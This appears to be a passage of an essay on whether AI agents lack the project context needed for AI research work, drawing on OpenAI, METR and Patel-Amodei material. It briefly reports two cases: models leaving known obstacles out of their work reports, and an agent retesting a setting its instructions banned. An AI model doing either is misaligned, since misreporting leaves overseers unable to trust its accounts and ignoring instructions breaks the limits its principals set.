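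The share of code that AI writes is a particularly poor measure of how well AI handles a project's context. An engineer may spend an hour explaining a project's history to an agent, which then writes all 200 lines of a change. Those lines count as AI-written, although the agent needed the engineer's knowledge to write them.

OpenAI measures whether agents succeed at research tasks and how often people have to help, and it first reported on this in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The person intervening might give the agent information about the codebase that it couldn't have found, correct a reasoning mistake, or change the agent's goal. Only the first would be evidence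 of missing context, and the published figure doesn't separate the three.

A later update, also titled *Research acceleration*, reports how often agents succeeded by OpenAI's own estimates.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 (%) | October 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23 | 46 |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13 | 35 |

Success on the longer tasks nearly tripled, but the gap between shorter and longer tasks barely changed, from 10 points in March to 11 in October. As a share of the score on shorter tasks, the gap shrank from 43% to 24%. As with the GraphWalks scores, whether agents are getting better at longer work depends on how one measures the loss.

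Success also varied by task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them and 25% that involved writing code for inference and serving (the systems that run finished models for users). Monitoring may be easier because the relevant information is mostly in one run's logs, while launching a run depends on settings in many places. This explanation is only a guess, since the tasks could also differ in length, difficulty or how OpenAI judged success.

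Token costs don't seem to be holding these researchers back. OpenAI values the median researcher's daily use in October at $2,400 at public prices, enough for about 14 of the 900,000-token sessions costed earlier. The benefit to the company is harder to determine. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the available computing power had also grown.

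OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a document on the model's abilities and risks, classifies Astra as the company's first externally released model to reach the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The tests behind that decision include Internal Research Debugging, in which the model receives the code and logs of a failed OpenAI experiment and has to identify the cause. This is much like the work in the learning rate example, except that OpenAI has already collected the material. The test therefore measures how well Astra uses what it receives and leaves out much of the searching. It is also poorly suited to failures whose cause lay in an unrecorded conversation.

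The other tests include speeding up the training of a small language model and writing faster code for an OpenAI chip. These tests have clear scores and seem to need little knowledge of a project's history. The system card also reports that Astra and the smaller model Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. That could make experiment histories less reliable, since the next agent might depend on the previous one's report.

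### An outside look at Anthropic

METR also studied Anthropic for 11 weeks in 2026, with access to internal data and staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main result that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI use but called that estimate very uncertain. Researchers were using the models mainly as assistants, and the models made few fully autonomous contributions.

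In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures for their own work, estimating that the latest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people put little effort into them and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. In METR's first trial, after all, developers believed that AI had cut the time they needed by 20% when it had increased it by 19%.

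Even if individual estimates are accurate, the overall gain could be much smaller. If AI made half of the work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the work as a whole would go only about 1.8 times as fast. Some of the unchanged half might depend on unwritten knowledge, but some would be waiting for training runs or deciding which experiments to run with scarce computing power.

METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion. Outsiders can't easily check this conclusion because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that explaining the speedup could help others go faster. In the same statement, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic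 Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said it was hard to tell how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

The report makes it less plausible that context limits prevent AI from helping much with research inside a laboratory. It doesn't show how much faster the work would go if models knew everything the staff know. METR also warned that the index behind its main result covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on work where unwritten judgement matters most.

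To isolate the effect of context, a laboratory could sort human interventions by what the person supplied. Better search would help if most interventions supplied facts already in the company's files, and better records would help if the facts came from someone's memory. Interventions that changed the agent's judgement when it already had all the facts would be harder to remove. Neither company has published such a breakdown.

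### Whether text can replace experience

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argued in a 2025 essay that current models are held back because they don't learn on the job. He had spent many hours trying to use them for transcripts and other tasks for his show. Their first attempts were often passable, but he couldn't train them as he would a new employee. In his view, people become valuable by building context, studying their own failures and making many small improvements.

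Patel compared a model's position to learning the saxophone from a teacher's written instructions. Each student plays once, makes a mistake and leaves, and the teacher writes down what went wrong for the next student. No student would learn to play this way, however good the instructions were. Patel expected summaries of past sessions to have the same weakness, especially outside software, where less of the work is already text.

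Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on Patel's podcast in February 2026 that models might not need to learn on the job as people do, because they bring broad knowledge from training and can pick up much of the rest from the context window. At about three-quarters of a word per token, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read a million tokens. As an example, Amodei said that a model can read a codebase into its window and get what a new engineer might take months to learn. He also saw lengthening the window as largely an engineering problem, and said that Anthropic was working on ways for models to keep learning.

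Patel replied that software is unusual because the codebase already serves as a written memory. The two men therefore agree more about programming than about other work. Machine learning engineering falls in between, because the code and logs are written down but the judgement about what to try next often isn't.

The size of the written record is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The developers in METR's first trial had each made about 1,500 commits to their projects. If the code and discussion for each commit took 2,000 tokens, the total would be 3 million tokens, which would fit in the largest windows now available. Codex's searchable record of earlier windows could also help an agent consult such a history without loading all of it.

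Amodei's argument also assumes that people can put what they know into text and that models can act on that text as people act on experience. The METR developer who struggled to explain an old data format to the model casts some doubt on the first assumption, though the difficulty was partly the effort required, and he could have written a comment beside the line. That assumption is harder to defend for an engineer who can tell from a loss curve that a run is in trouble but can't explain how they know.

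Amazon's research agent seems to have retested a setting that its instructions banned, which is a problem for the second. A person who had lost several experiments to the same mistake would probably not have needed a note. But an agent that ignores a note today may be running on a weak model, and a better one might follow it. Patel's saxophone comparison doesn't rule this out, because physical skill is unusually hard to put into words, while a result such as "this rate diverged at this batch size" is easy to write down.

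A model could also gain experience through further training on a project's history, instead of relying on text in its context window. This would raise difficulties, such as keeping the model's knowledge current as the code changes and correcting false beliefs it has learned. But if it worked, much of what Patel describes would turn out to be a limitation of current methods.

METR's first trial suggests a way to test the disagreement. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and their advantage over AI was greatest on the tasks they knew best. Researchers could follow agents on one training codebase for several months, giving some the full written record of their earlier work and starting others fresh on each task. They could then see whether the agents with a record narrow the gap with the project's engineers as the record grows, or stop improving while the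 engineers continue to learn.
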